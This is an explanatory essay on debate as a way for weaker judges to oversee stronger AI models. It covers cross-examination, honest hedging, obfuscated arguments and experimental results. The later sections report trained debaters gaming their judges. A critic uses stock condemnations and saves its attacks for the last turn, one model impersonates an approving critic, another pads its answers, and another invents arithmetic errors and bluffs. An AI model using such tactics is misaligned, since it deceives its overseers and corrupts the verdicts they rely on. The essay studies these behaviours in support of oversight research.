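Because nobody knows d and h, a rule that puts evasive debaters at a disadvantage without asking the judge to infer anything about honesty has some merit. Barnes and colleagues proposed one as part of *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy can't adjust its answer to suit what has happened since. The question and the answer may each be up to 200 characters long. A debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which exchange to show the judge. The judge doesn't have to read the rest, so stalling doesn't use up the judge's patience.

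One debater kept changing what "the iceberg" meant. The questioner can ask a copy of that debater whether the iceberg's displacement is that of the ice alone or of the ice and the air together. If the copy chooses the ice alone, it no longer follows that water spills over. If the copy chooses both, the claim that the iceberg sinks lower is false, because the air escapes rather than sinking.

The copy may also refuse to answer, or reply that neither description is right. The questioner then rewords the question, as they would for a debater who rejects its framing, and keeps any further refusal to show the judge. The questioner can also hold the debater to that refusal, since a debater who won't affirm a claim isn't allowed to rely on it later.

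A judge can avoid much of the difficulty with honest non-answers by not letting debaters rely later on a claim they declined to affirm. Suppose the judge asks whether Mara had read the pressure gauge, and a debater replies that the text doesn't settle it. The judge doesn't have to decide whether that reply is candid or evasive, but the debater can't argue two rounds later that Mara knew the pressure was dangerous because she had read the gauge. This rule doesn't hurt an honest debater whose case doesn't depend on the gauge, but it forces a dishonest one who needs the claim to affirm it and risk a refutation.

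Asking several copies of a debater also makes it hard for the debater to avoid answering by refusing only some of the time. If each copy independently refuses nine times out of ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies will answer. But the same procedure can catch honest debaters who are careless. If each of an honest debater's ten copies independently has a 5% chance of giving a badly worded answer, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer to show the judge.

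The rule still depends on the judge recognising the claim when the debater rewords it. A debater who has declined to say that Mara read the gauge might later argue that she "was aware of the readings", and a judge who hasn't read the story may not know whether this is the same claim. A debater could also make few claims and spend the debate attacking the other side's. The stricter format limits this by requiring both debaters to support their positions with two to four claims in each round, but the free-form story debates do not.

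Barnes and colleagues saw that an evasive debater might defeat cross-examination by never saying anything specific enough to be refuted or to contradict something else. They answered that nobody can advance an argument without making specific claims, and that cross-examination should force a debater to commit to those claims early. They were hopeful, but conceded that some dishonest strategy might still break the method, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency".

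## Honest debaters who hedge or leave a question open

Judges who hold non-answers against debaters will sometimes hold them against the honest one. Two studies give some idea of how often this decides a debate, because the researchers reviewed each wrong verdict and recorded what had happened. The honest debater lost 16% of the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, and 12% of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran with language models as debaters and people as judges.

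### Unanswered points in lost debates

Both teams tagged each wrong verdict with every problem they found in it. Four of the tags are somewhat related to honest debaters who leave things open. The teams published percentages without counts. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of verdicts if the first study had 24 wrong debate verdicts and the second had 57, so the table uses those totals.

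| Problem | Study | Share of wrong verdicts | Likely number | Share of all debates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | Michael and colleagues | 21% | 5 | 3% |
| Judge decided on superficial behaviour | Michael and colleagues | 13% | 3 | 2% |
| Honest debater didn't respond adequately to the opponent | Khan and colleagues | 26% | 15 | 3% |
| Honest debater left a judge's question unanswered | Khan and colleagues | 5% | 3 | 0.6% |

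These numbers are small enough for luck to matter. Five debates out of 154 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 7%. Khan and colleagues had more verdicts, but these covered only 47 questions, with several judges for each, so one unresponsive debater could account for several of the 15 losses.

The 0.6% figure is also too low for debates in which the judge can ask questions, because Khan and colleagues pooled interactive debates with static ones, where the judge cannot ask any. Their judges did about the same amount of work under each protocol, so roughly half the debates were interactive. In those, an honest debater lost after leaving a judge's question unanswered a little over 1% of the time.

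None of these figures measures how often judges punish honest hedging, because neither team counted hedges. Ignoring an objection is different from hedging, since a debater who replies "the text does not say" has at least responded. The tag for superficial behaviour might cover judges who disliked a hesitant tone, but it might equally cover judges who trusted a debater for sounding modest.

The 24 wrong verdicts in the human debates have about 58 tags between them, so an honest debater's silence was often only one of several problems. The silence may not have been the debater's fault in some cases, because six of the 24 judges stopped after the opening statements and gave nobody a chance to respond.

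Both teams examined only wrong verdicts, which is the biggest gap in their evidence. Suppose a judge is 95% confident in the right answer, the honest debater admits that the story is unclear on some point, and the judge drops to 70% and ends the debate. The verdict is still correct, so it is left out of the table, even though the admission worsened the judge's log score by 0.44 bits. The studies do put an upper limit on the debates lost through hedging, which is the 16% or 12% that honest debaters lost for any reason.

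Michael and colleagues provide a little evidence about the debates that judges got right. After every debate, the judge rated how well the debaters had dealt with each other's arguments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (addressed everything). Human debaters averaged 2.5, so they must have left points unanswered quite often, usually without making the honest side lose. But the average combines honest and dishonest debaters, and the judges gave their ratings after learning the right answer, which may have influenced the ratings.

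Researchers could test the effect of hedging directly by showing the same turn to some judges with the hedge and to others without it. Failing that, they could compare how judges' credences changed after hedged and unhedged turns by honest debaters, since judges in the human debates stated their credences every round. The comparison would be rough, because debaters hedge when their evidence is weak, and weak evidence should lower a judge's credence anyway.

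### Reasons for an honest hedge

Sometimes the story never states the answer outright, and a debater who truthfully says so has no quote to offer the judge. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer, and in 14%, reaching it took large inferences or guesses. When they surveyed 16 of their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

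Participants in the human study noted in feedback sessions that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence for the other answer can simply say there isn't any. Judges who know this have reason to discount the same words from an honest expert, but they don't always do so. The honest consultant on "The Desert and the Stars" began by saying there was "genuinely no evidence referring to women's authority explicitly". The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 41% to 50% after that turn, and eventually to 98%.

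Honest debaters may also doubt the answer they are defending. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the answer marked correct was actually correct. The debaters rated it evenly arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right another 3%. So in roughly one debate in eight, an honest debater who argued with complete confidence would have been overstating the case.

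An expert may know what is true without knowing why. Barnes and colleagues tried a physics question about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed what happens, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation. An honest debater could only have said, "I know what it does, but I can't tell you why." The team didn't expect debate to work on such questions, so they looked for others that people could answer by understanding the problem. That was sensible for the experiment, but it means honest debaters had less occasion to admit ignorance in the physics debates than real experts probably would in their own disputes.

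Dishonest debaters hedge too. In the five human debates that Michael and colleagues picked at random, the dishonest debater admitted that evidence was missing or indirect in three, and the honest debater in one. In "The Five Hells of Orion", for example, the dishonest debater conceded that the story doesn't explicitly describe one character as excited, then cited a grin as evidence of excitement. The honest side usually has better evidence, so it has less to admit.

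A judge who became more doubtful after each of these admissions would therefore have been right more often than wrong, and a suitable likelihood ratio would justify some penalty. But the penalty also falls on an honest debater when the story doesn't contain the evidence. The judge can reduce this problem by asking whether an honest debater would expect to find evidence on that point. The story may well not mention whether Mara read the pressure gauge, so admitting to finding nothing about it should count for little. A debater who can't find whether the crew survived deserves more suspicion.

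### Candour in "Rx" and "Jupiter's Joke"

In a debate about a story called "Rx", the judge seems at first to have clearly punished a debater for candour. The question was what the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor specialised in. One debater had to defend "Blood, Brain" and the other "Unknown". The first debater opened by saying that neither answer was correct, and quoted the story to show that the specialties are medicine and surgery.

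The first debater then tried to guess what the question writer had been thinking. The Red Doctor does work with blood, but the debater admitted that the evidence linking the Green Doctor with brains was "sparser". In an opening statement written at the same time, the opponent said there was no proof at all that the Green Doctor handled brains, and falsely claimed that the two doctors simply divide their tasks equally.

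The judge stayed at 50%. In the next round, the first debater corrected the opponent's mistake and again called the evidence about brains sparse. The opponent accused the first debater of grasping at straws. The judge, now "deeply confused", moved to 60% for "Unknown", citing the lack of evidence about the Green Doctor as one reason.

But the question writer had marked "Unknown" as correct, so the candid debater was technically the *dishonest* one, and the verdict against them counts as correct. The verdict was also reasonable, because the judge had to work out which answer the question writer had chosen, and the lack of support for half of one answer was a good reason to prefer the other. The judge also moved only ten points. Still, because the question was faulty and neither side had a true answer to defend, the debater who described the story more accurately lost ground, partly through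 their own admission.

In "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater made a mistake about where some emeralds were hidden. When the opponent pointed it out, the honest debater admitted it and said they had read too quickly.

The judge still asked them to account for "the lie". They admitted the mistake a second time and explained why it didn't affect their case. The judge, who had earlier suspected them of misusing a quotation, counted it as a second lie and voted against them.

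The judge punished the honest debater most for an admitted error, which is different from a hedge. The judge was entitled to trust the debater less after getting a fact wrong, but should not have called the error a lie. A debater who means to deceive has little reason to concede a point as soon as an opponent raises it, so the prompt correction should have counted as some evidence of good faith.

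### Why an ambiguous debater can't simply lose

Much honest vagueness comes from lack of space. In the structured physics debates, a debater had 250 characters for a main claim and two to four supporting claims, or about 60 characters per claim with three supporting claims. Claims were often about something like the displacement due to the iceberg. Barnes and colleagues point out that even if everyone agrees on whether "the iceberg" includes the trapped air, its displacement could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the larger volume of water that its weight pushes aside.

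A rule that any debater who argues ambiguously loses would penalize honest debaters as well as dishonest ones who switch between meanings. Suppose the honest debater writes, "The iceberg's displacement doesn't change when the air escapes." This is true of the ice and air together but false of the ice alone, so the honest debater would lose under the rule. A dishonest debater could also win easily by searching the opponent's turn for a loose phrase and demanding a verdict.

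Longer turns would help only partly. To give a judge something small enough to check, debaters have to take one step out of a long argument, and the step loses some of its context. In the mathematical version of the problem, the debaters argue about a computation whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read. One debater gives a short description of the state halfway through, and many exact states fit it. Some of them follow from the starting point and others lead to the claimed result, but if the result is false, none does both. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but can't say which half contains the error, because that depends on which state the opponent meant.

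An honest argument has at least one reading on which *every* step holds, whereas the dishonest argument about the iceberg needs one reading for the first step and another for the second. A judge who finds a phrase ambiguous should therefore ask the debater to choose a meaning and then check whether the rest of the argument still holds. Cross-examining saved copies of a debater does this without using up the judge's time.

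Two other rules from the physics project make honest imprecision less damaging to a debater. A debater may concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, so somebody who accepts "you mean the ice and air together" loses nothing by being corrected. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of the project's later work, also describes a "question-definer" who settles what the original puzzle means. This person sees only the debaters' questions about the puzzle's wording, not the debate or the answer. A debater who honestly says "that depends what you mean" gets a quick ruling, and one who says it only to stall gains very little.

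### Putting a number on doubt

A hedge such as "probably" is hard to reward because nobody knows exactly what it commits the debater to. If debaters state probabilities, the judge can at least compare them, but some ways of comparing them reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge finds out whether the claim is true and picks whoever put more probability on the correct answer, the dishonest debater will win 98 times out of 100. A debater trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to overstate its confidence in such claims.

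The proposed remedy is to score debaters with a rule like the logarithmic one used for judges in the story debates, and to train them for the highest average score. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim is true and the overconfident debater scores 0.03 bits more than the honest one. In the other two, the claim is false and the honest debater scores 7.6 bits more. On average, the honest debater scores 0.12 bits more per claim.

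Candour therefore helps a debater only in the long run, and only if something eventually settles whether each claim was true. In a single debate, the overconfident debater will nearly always look slightly better. The story debates protected honest debaters even less, because a debater's score depended entirely on the judge's final credence, so an honest admission helped only if it made the judge trust the debater more.

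Language-model judges may be even harder on a debater with little to say. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge a tournament among debaters told to write about 100, 200 or 300 words, and longer arguments won more often. Their model judges favoured longer arguments even when those were of lower quality. "The story doesn't say" is a very short argument, and a dishonest opponent can write more by adding suggestive details. The team responded by rejecting arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They measured the effect of length, not hedging, so a penalty for short admissions is only a plausible guess, and the models are now old.

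### When nobody can find the mistake

The hardest case for a judge is a debater who says the opponent's argument contains a mistake but can't say where it is. An evader might say this about a sound argument, but it can also be true. Barnes and Christiano call arguments that put an honest debater in this position *obfuscated arguments*. The conclusion is false and both debaters know it, but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the flawed one.

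In the simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a published number more than 600 digits long, has smaller prime factors. It does, and the honest debater can prove this with a test that recognises non-prime numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false.

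An honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could keep narrowing the range of possible factors until only one was left, and so factor the number. Factoring a number is far harder than showing that it isn't prime. So the honest debater can only say that one of the two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They worry more about a general recipe that works without any special mathematics:

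1. Pick a claim related to the false conclusion that seems about as likely to be true as false.
2. Assert that claim, and assert that the conclusion follows from it. Because the conclusion is false, one of these two statements must be false as well, but neither debater knows which.
3. Support each of the two statements in the same way, with a new uncertain claim for each.

In the formal-logic version, the second split produces four statements. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After ten splits there are 1,024 statements, still with only one false. A judge who checked 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding it. If the judge asks about any one statement, the honest debater has to reply that it is almost certainly true, which sounds like giving in.

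Judges can't believe every debater who claims that an argument has a mistake in it somewhere, because a dishonest debater could then reject any long, correct argument by claiming the same. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is safe to trust and the other says isn't, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

Honest arguments aren't reliably simpler, either. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments, which reached 20 or 30 statements and were still far from complete. Where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap in their confidence was about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

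One rule does account for honest ignorance correctly when there are two claims. The debater states the second probability on the assumption that the first claim is true. On RSA-2048, the honest debater could give the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. Two separate ratings of 50% would wrongly imply a 25% chance that both claims were true. But the full set of rules, including this one, still didn't solve the problem for long arguments.

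A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should instead start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist may have solved enough problems to feel that one approach will turn messy and another won't, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. If so, "I'm fairly sure, but I can't show you" will often be an honest answer, and a judge who accepts only what debaters can demonstrate will reject a lot of real knowledge.

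It is less clear how often obfuscated arguments would decide real debates. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build one for every physics question they had been studying. But according to a reply under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. In unstructured debates, the dishonest side also had easier tricks.

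Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments a significant problem in the story debates, as one would expect when most disputed claims are about a text that both debaters can search. An honest debater who says "I know it's wrong, but I can't say where" therefore has much less excuse in a story debate than in a debate about physics.

### Letting a debater answer with probabilities

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a newer protocol called *prover-estimator debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how probable each claim is. Under the older rules, a debater who can't point to a flaw loses, but an estimator can doubt an argument without knowing where it goes wrong. The designers aim to set the rewards so that obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw among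 many plausible steps, are no longer a winning strategy.

This requires more of an honest debater than a vague "I'm not sure", and the numbers may have to be very precise. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must hold. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance, the whole argument has a 37% chance of holding. At 99.99% per step, it has a 90% chance. The verdict therefore depends on a difference in confidence that hardly anybody could detect for a single step.

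The protocol therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call a stability assumption, that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Where the assumption fails, the protocol returns no answer. They regard this as safe, since no answer is better than a false one, but point out that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if it left a large fraction of the questions that matter unanswered.

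## Evasive answers from language-model debaters

People who dodge a question have usually understood it, but a language model may give a non-answer because it has lost track of the question or because its instructions rule out the true answer. These replies look much like deliberate evasion, so a judge who treats every non-answer from a model as concealment will sometimes mistake an error or instruction-following for dishonesty.

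### GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues also ran story debates with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, in place of the human debaters. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 on the 1-to-5 scale for how well debaters dealt with each other's arguments, while people averaged 2.5. Repetition made up 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted, and one judge called an exchange "circular".

GPT-4 argued both sides of these debates, so the honest debater was unresponsive too, and a non-answer was only weak evidence of dishonesty. Nobody counted the non-answers on each side, but the dishonest debater was probably not much more likely to give one than the honest debater.

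In the consultancies, judges reached the right verdict 87% of the time when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it was defending the right one, although one would expect a dishonest expert to be harder to judge. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 argued badly for either answer. A judge who disbelieves consultants who can't produce good evidence will be right about the dishonest ones but will also disbelieve some honest ones.

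Judges could still tell honest consultants from dishonest ones to some extent, since they rejected 26% of the honest ones and 87% of the dishonest ones. Even a clumsy consultant arguing for the true answer will sometimes quote the passage that proves it. But GPT-4 wasn't a capable deceiver, so the 87% rejection rate is poor evidence that questioning works against one.

### Model judges as questioners

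Khan and colleagues found that letting language-model judges ask questions didn't make debates more accurate. The questions may add little because the opponent already points out the weak points in an argument. Consultants defending wrong answers did become less persuasive over more rounds, perhaps because they ran out of plausible evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar result with a newer model, Qwen3.5-122B. Questions from the judge had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs, so the later experiments omitted them. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so they had less to ask about than judges in a story debate.

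Their transcripts suggest another reason why questions might not help. They tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, and debate improved the judge's verdicts in three. In the other two, the judge checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic joined the debate, and treated the critic's speech as testimony to summarise. A judge that only summarises is unlikely to notice that a reply doesn't answer the question, even when the judge asked the question itself.

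Carro and colleagues had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, question a consultant, the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5. They told the judge to probe the parts of the consultant's reasoning that it believed were flawed and to "make inconsistencies obvious". The judge chose the right answer 84% of the time before the consultancies and 77% afterwards. Questioning may not have caused this drop, because the same judge's accuracy also fell from 85% to 79% after debates in which it asked no questions, though that second fall could be chance.

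In another version, the researchers gave each judge a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the sessions and false in the rest. After the consultancies, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges given a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for those given a false one. The consultant evidently moved judges away from their initial beliefs, whether true or false.

### People questioning recent models

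In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people question a model directly. The 68 participants judged whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and had reference sources to cite.

In the consultancies, the consultant argued its case, answered the participant's questions in a second round, and gave its final evidence in a third. Because only one round was set aside for answers, a participant who got a vague reply had little chance to ask again. The judge of "Muck Man" could ask again, and needed several attempts to get the missing words. In the debates, participants had a turn after each pair of speeches and could question either side.

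Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, including 80 from consultancies and 92 from debates where judges answered the same question before and after the debate. Judges read the debates as finished transcripts. In the consultancies, participants exchanged messages with Claude Opus 4.5 on a chat platform, so they evidently asked their own questions. The researchers told Claude to "address the judge's questions" but reminded it that winning was the main objective.

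Accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75% in these consultancies but rose 16 points in the debates. Converting the percentages in both studies back into numbers of judgments shows where the difference came from.

| Study and format | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
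| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

Consultants corrected mistaken judges about as often as debates did, but they also talked far more judges out of right answers. An opponent seems to have protected judges who were already right, and the chance to ask questions didn't give them the same protection.

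The second study is small, so its gain is uncertain. The debate judges happened to start ten points below the consultancy judges, and chance could explain the gap between the final accuracies (57.6% and 48.75%). The first study has many more sessions and shows the same pattern, so the pattern is more believable than either set of figures from the second study.

Rahman and colleagues also separated sessions by whether the consultant was right. In their combined figures, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant defended a falsehood. In 2023, judges facing dishonest GPT-4 consultants had been right 87% of the time.

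That is a very large drop, but better models are only one possible cause. The story judges had no prior opinion about the plot, could ask questions for as long as they liked, and could demand certified quotes from the only relevant text. Participants judging claims about COVID-19 had none of these advantages.

Both studies compared accuracy, confidence and changes of mind, which don't show whether the consultants answered participants' questions, but the confidence figures give a hint. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger rise than in their debates (58 to 68). People who felt that a consultant was stonewalling them are unlikely to have become so sure. Either the consultants mostly gave answers that sounded responsive, or people didn't notice when they failed to.

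### Answers that the instructions forbid

When a language model defends a false answer, the experimenter may have already decided how far it should go in concealing the truth, a choice human debaters make for themselves. Carro and colleagues forbade their consultants to concede and required every argument to fit a general belief about the topic, even if this conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

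One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The false answer was paired with the belief that nobody has ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. If a judge asked the consultant defending that answer whether Concorde carried paying passengers, the consultant would have to address the question without saying anything that assumes Concorde worked as advertised, so it could only lie or dodge. The consultant on the other side wouldn't have this problem, because its required belief is true.

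On a question like this, a non-answer would be good evidence that the consultant was defending the false statement. It would be much weaker evidence about the model's general honesty, because the same model would have answered easily if it had been assigned the true statement. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to use debate to find out whether a model is trustworthy, but not to a judge who only has to pick an answer.

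Instructions can also require a non-answer from a debater who is on the right side of the argument or who doesn't know. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model called Alice solves a mathematics problem and a critic called Bob argues against the solution. If Bob can't find a mistake, one version of the instructions tells Bob not to suggest that the solution is correct, but to point to the part that most needs checking. The stated reason, that Bob may have missed something, is sensible. But the judge then gets a vague remark about, say, step four whether Bob suspects a real error or has found nothing.

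A debater's silence is hard to interpret without knowing its instructions. If the instructions forbid admitting that it found nothing, the lack of an admission is very weak evidence that it found something.

### Simulated witnesses under oath

*Reading Between The Lines* has the most direct measurements of model evasion under questioning. It describes WitnessSim, a program that lets lawyers practise depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before a trial, with witnesses played by a language model. Lawyers have to learn how to get straight answers from reluctant witnesses.

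In one test, the researchers gave the model an evasive personality and asked it six questions in each of 300 settings drawn from real testimony in opioid lawsuits. Three questions were trivial, such as whether the witness was in a deposition, and three were about damaging or disputed facts. The researchers asked each question in a fresh copy of the same session so that an awkward question couldn't affect the next reply. Another model scored each reply 0 for a direct answer, 1 for mild evasion, and 2 for a refusal or clear deflection.

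The average was 0.45 for trivial questions and 1.02 for sensitive ones, and the witness was more evasive about the sensitive matters in 86% of the settings. A person with something to hide would probably behave the same way. This suggests that a judge should pay attention to which questions a debater leaves open, since a debater who is vague about everything may not be hiding anything.

However, the simulator was built to behave like this. Each witness has a list of sensitive topics, and when a question shares enough words with one of them, the program raises a stress score that lowers the witness's composure and can impair recall. The program passes these values to the model along with the question. So the result mainly shows that the design works, and is weak evidence of whether a model would become selectively evasive by itself. The scoring also counts hedges as mild evasion, and "walk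 me through what you know" is harder to answer directly than "is this your name?"

The six-question test used only evasive witnesses, but a judge would also need to know how honest ones respond. A separate test asked cooperative witnesses whether they had personally "dropped the ball" over some damaging fact. By the automated labels, 35% shifted responsibility to a team or a process and only 1% accepted the blame outright. The 35% is rough, because human annotators often disagreed with the labels for the different kinds of reply. Accepting full blame also isn't always the honest answer. Still, models told to cooperate deflected often enough that a judge couldn't safely treat deflection as proof of bad faith.

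When the lawyer narrowed the question and told evasive witnesses to answer only that, 93% of them gave a substantive answer, though many still hedged. Models learn to follow instructions, so it may be easier to get a direct answer from them than from a determined person. The consultant in a debate experiment has a competing instruction to win, so the figure may not apply there.

The length of cooperative witnesses' answers also depended on the type of question, averaging 176 words for open questions, 87 for closed questions and 68 for high-pressure ones. A judge worried about a debater using up the time could therefore ask something with a short answer.

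A judge looking for verbatim repetition, one of GPT-4's more visible faults, would have caught these witnesses less often. In 900 sessions, the researchers asked the same question five times in a row and found no two answers within a session that were identical or nearly so. The witnesses reworded the same answer each time. A judge would have to notice that the fifth answer added nothing to the first, which is more work than spotting a repeated sentence.

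Debate researchers could borrow the method of questioning copies of the same session. They could assign a model the right answer in one copy and the wrong answer in another, ask both the same questions, and count the non-answers from each. A judge could then calculate the likelihood ratio from the two rates of non-answers, at least for that model and that kind of question.

### Training for a judge's approval

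The models discussed so far were following prompts. In the original proposal, debaters learn from winning and losing, which could teach them to evade questions if judges don't penalize it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models against copies of themselves on the story questions and found that judges became more accurate. The overall effect is encouraging, but accuracy can rise even if debaters learn some bad habits.

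In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) examined what debaters learned. One model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy of the model criticised it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right, and its verdict decided the reward. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct.

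The critic learned to condemn every solution in much the same terms, such as "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". This is close to a stock reply, since it doesn't identify any mistake. As a result, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

In the longer version of the game, the proposer could reply to the first criticism, and the critic then had the last word. The critic learned what the researchers call a back-stab. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and attacked it only in the final turn, when nobody could answer. A stalling debater might hold back a disputed point in much the same way. Wells and colleagues suggest making the final statements simultaneous, or penalising a critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious.

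Solutions nevertheless became more accurate over training. All of this evidence comes from a few runs with a single random seed, and the researchers present it as an illustration. They mention that when both debaters proposed their own solutions, these were often nearly identical, and the debaters sometimes argued about irrelevant details. A judge could easily mistake that for an attempt to change the subject, when the debaters had nothing important to disagree about.

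*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes training Alice both with and without a critic. Without one, Alice learned to write the other participants' lines, including approving remarks from an imaginary critic. One such solution, to a puzzle about letters in an in-tray, included the line "Bob can't find flaws". The answer was wrong, but the judge accepted it. This sort of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Alice also learned to reject questions by declaring the problems flawed.

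Once Alice faced a real critic, she stopped impersonating people but still occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. In one example the team published, Bob objected to how a correct solution handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

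Without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Training therefore rewarded a kind of padding until the team had to limit the criticisms to 150 words or fewer.

Some of these habits resemble evasion, but neither Wells and colleagues nor the DeepMind team tested evasion under questioning. Their judges only read and voted, so no debater had to answer a judge's question. These experiments can't show whether training makes debaters more or less evasive. The descriptions of what the models learned also come mostly from reading transcripts, without counts for most of the behaviours.

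More rounds of debate may limit how much debaters exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several replies and keeping the ones the judge preferred. When this led debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, adding rounds reduced the problem. The researchers also found that improving only the proposer, against a fixed critic, worked about as well as improving both sides.

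In one of the DeepMind experiments, specific falsehoods evidently worked better than vagueness, which suggests that they might replace evasion under pressure. The team told Bob to mislead the judge. At first, Bob was vague and pedantic about the wording of the problem, and often missed obvious errors. After training against a weakened judge, Bob invented arithmetic mistakes and bluffed frequently, and the judge believed the false claims.
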